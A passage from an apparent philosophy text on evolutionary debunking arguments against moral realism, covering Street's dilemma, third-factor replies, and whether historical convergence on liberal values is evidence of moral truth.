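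Her claim does not require innate moral rules. She thinks selection worked on simpler tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, and that differences between people's considered judgments come mostly from culture and upbringing. She admits that the evolutionary story is speculative and asks what would follow if it were roughly right.

Realists then have to say how moral truths are related to the selection that shaped our values. Street argues that neither possible answer is any good:

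- If there is no relation, selection pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had ended up anywhere near it. Careful reflection would not help much, because we examine some of our values by relying on others that have the same origin.
- If there is a relation, it is presumably that ancestors who could detect moral truths survived better than those who could not. Street thinks that this is bad science. Parents who felt drawn to feed their children had more surviving descendants, and we can explain this without supposing that they had detected a duty to do it.

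*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the idea that our ancestors detected moral facts and argues that the main objections to it fail. The idea is more plausible if goodness consists in meeting human needs, as naturalists like Boyd hold. People who noticed what injured or comforted their neighbours probably got on better with them, and on Boyd's view they were noticing something about what is good. Non-naturalists cannot say this so easily, since they do not think that moral facts affect anything we can observe.

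### Third factors

Non-naturalists usually reply that two things can be correlated without either influencing the other. Low air pressure, for example, causes both falling barometers and storms. In *Taking Morality Seriously*, Enoch suggests a similar third factor, which is that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection led people to value things that help them survive, such as looking after children and cooperating. If survival is good, these things tend to be good as well, so people's values roughly match the moral truth even though the truth did not cause them. Erik Wielenberg gave a related explanation of beliefs about rights in 2010. If any creature able to think about its own rights has some, then evolution, by giving human beings this ability, gave them both rights and the means to believe in them, and anyone who believes that she has rights is correct.

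The common objection is that these replies rely on moral assumptions to defend moral beliefs. Enoch assumes that survival is good, and Wielenberg assumes that having a certain kind of mind gives a being rights. Street would say that we accept such premises only because of the influences she is asking about. A defender of caste could argue in the same way that a stable hierarchy is good, that his ancestors taught their children to respect hierarchy because it kept the village stable, and that what they taught was therefore true.

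Third-factor theorists may answer that we can defend our most basic beliefs only by relying on some of them. Scientists explain why eyesight is generally reliable by describing light, objects and eyes, which they know about partly by looking. This is a fair point, but studying the eye could have shown that eyesight was unreliable, and it did reveal illusions and a blind spot. It is hard to see how Enoch's explanation could have shown that our values were unreliable, since whatever values selection produced would tend to favour survival.

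Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, discusses a claim that evolution would lead us to accept, that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. He tries to avoid assuming that it is true by considering both possibilities. If it is true, evolution pushed our values roughly in the right direction. If it is false, most of our values are mistaken, and realists should accept that. Street's argument adds nothing in either case to the doubts realists already had. This shows that realism is consistent with the evolutionary story, but not whether the claim about pleasure and pain is true, which is what we wanted to know.

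Vavova uses her own rule against arguments like Street's. She argues that to have good reason to think evolution misled us, we need some idea of what the moral truth is, and we have none if we set aside all our moral beliefs. Street replies that we can still estimate the odds that our values are right. She compares realists to people who think they have won a lottery, because there are countless possible sets of values and realists have no independent sign that theirs is the right one.

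Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, replies that this works only if creatures with other values would really disagree with us. Perhaps their word for "wrong" would mean something else, as in Davidson's argument about translation. Their beliefs might then be true as well, and there would be no moral lottery. He thinks intuition cannot settle whether they would disagree, and asks whether it is really obvious that ancient Egyptians and Aztecs disagreed about whether human sacrifice was "permissible". But if they did not disagree, it becomes harder to say that the Aztecs were mistaken, as most realists want to.

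If Street's evolutionary story is right, the obviousness of the belief that we should look after our children is much weaker evidence for it than it seems. That does not make the belief false or improbable, since the probability in the first row of the table stays at its starting value. But it is hard to say what the starting probability should be for our most basic moral beliefs, because we have so little other evidence for them.

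### Why constructivists and relativists have less to fear

The argument works only if moral truth is independent of our values, so that evolution or upbringing could have failed to bring our values into line with it. Street herself holds that what a person has reason to do follows from that person's own values. On her view, the forces that shaped the values also shaped the reasons, so the match between them is not a coincidence that needs explaining.

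Relativists can say something similar about upbringing. A child in Britain learns that cars drive on the left because that is the rule there, and her parents would have taught her differently if the rule were different, so her belief belongs in the third row of the table. If moral truth is relative to a society's standards, and parents mostly pass those standards on, a child's moral beliefs are about as trustworthy as her beliefs about traffic rules. Individual parents may still get the standards wrong, and a relativist who ties morality to what a society *would* accept on reflection must allow that upbringing can mislead a whole generation.

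Other constructivists are only partly protected from such doubts. Upbringing can certainly mislead people about which principles others could reasonably reject, as it did in the village with one well. On Scanlon's theory, they can correct the mistake by thinking about the complaints of the families at the stream, without having to detect any independent moral fact. But the theory also relies on truths about reasons that it does not construct, and Street can ask how evolution would have enabled us to know them.

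Immunity to debunking is a weak argument for a theory, since a theory on which all our moral beliefs are true would be even safer. Street's view is immune only because it ties reasons so closely to people's values, and for the same reason it has to allow that Caligula may have good reason to torture.

### Do societies converge on the truth?

If upbringing were unconnected with moral truth, we might expect moral codes to drift in no particular direction. Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016) that over the last few centuries they have mostly moved towards liberal values, by which he means treating people as moral equals, respecting their dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion. Slavery was once legal in much of the world and is now illegal almost everywhere. Most countries have given women the vote, and governments that torture people now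 usually deny it.

Huemer argues that this change was too quick for biological evolution, and that if each culture simply passed on its own values, we would not expect so many cultures to move the same way. He thinks a better explanation is that moral truths exist and people can partly see them. On his account, a few people who are less biased than their neighbours notice that an accepted practice is wrong, and over time they persuade others.

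This would be good evidence if societies had reached liberal values independently. Suppose each society has a 0.9 chance of accepting a true claim and a 0.6 chance of accepting a false one, as in the second row. One society's agreement then raises the probability that a claim is true from 0.5 to 0.6. If ten societies accept it independently, the odds in its favour are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.98. But if nine of them copied the first, the probability stays at 0.6.

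Societies have plainly copied one another a lot. Poorer countries have imitated the laws and schools of rich and successful ones. They have also adopted neckties, and nobody thinks neckties spread because people discovered a truth about how to dress. Power has also mattered. In the nineteenth century the British navy seized slave ships, and Britain pressed other states to sign treaties against the trade. Japanese women gained the vote in 1945, under American occupation. If the Axis powers had won the Second World War, a philosopher might now be asking why societies had converged on authoritarian values.

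Trade is a third rival explanation. People who deal with strangers for a living gain from treating them fairly, and employers of free workers may have little use for slavery. Unlike imitation and power, trade could explain why liberal values arose. But economic interest does not explain everything. The historian Seymour Drescher argued in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain acted against its economic interest when it abolished its slave trade in 1807, because its slave colonies were still thriving.

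Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer a different explanation in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that people are disposed to care only about their own group when they face disease, hunger or hostile neighbours, and can extend their concern to others when life becomes safer. This would explain how liberal values could spread in rich and peaceful countries without any copying, and it suggests that people will become less liberal if conditions get worse. Huemer could accept much of this and say that fear clouds people's moral judgment, as it does their other judgments. But one could equally say that safety distorts it, and we cannot tell from the history of opinion which condition leads to better moral judgment.

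None of the rival explanations fully accounts for the people who began the change. In 1688, long before abolition was popular or convenient, four settlers at Germantown in Pennsylvania signed a protest against slavery. They appealed to the rule that we should treat others as we want to be treated, and asked readers how they would like to be slaves. Huemer can say that they saw a moral truth their neighbours had missed. But they reached it by applying a rule their neighbours also professed, so a relativist can treat them like the abolitionist of 1850. A constructivist can say that they had worked out what nobody in a slave's position could reasonably accept. Even if reasoning explains the convergence better than trade, power and imitation do, it may not have been reasoning about stance-independent facts.
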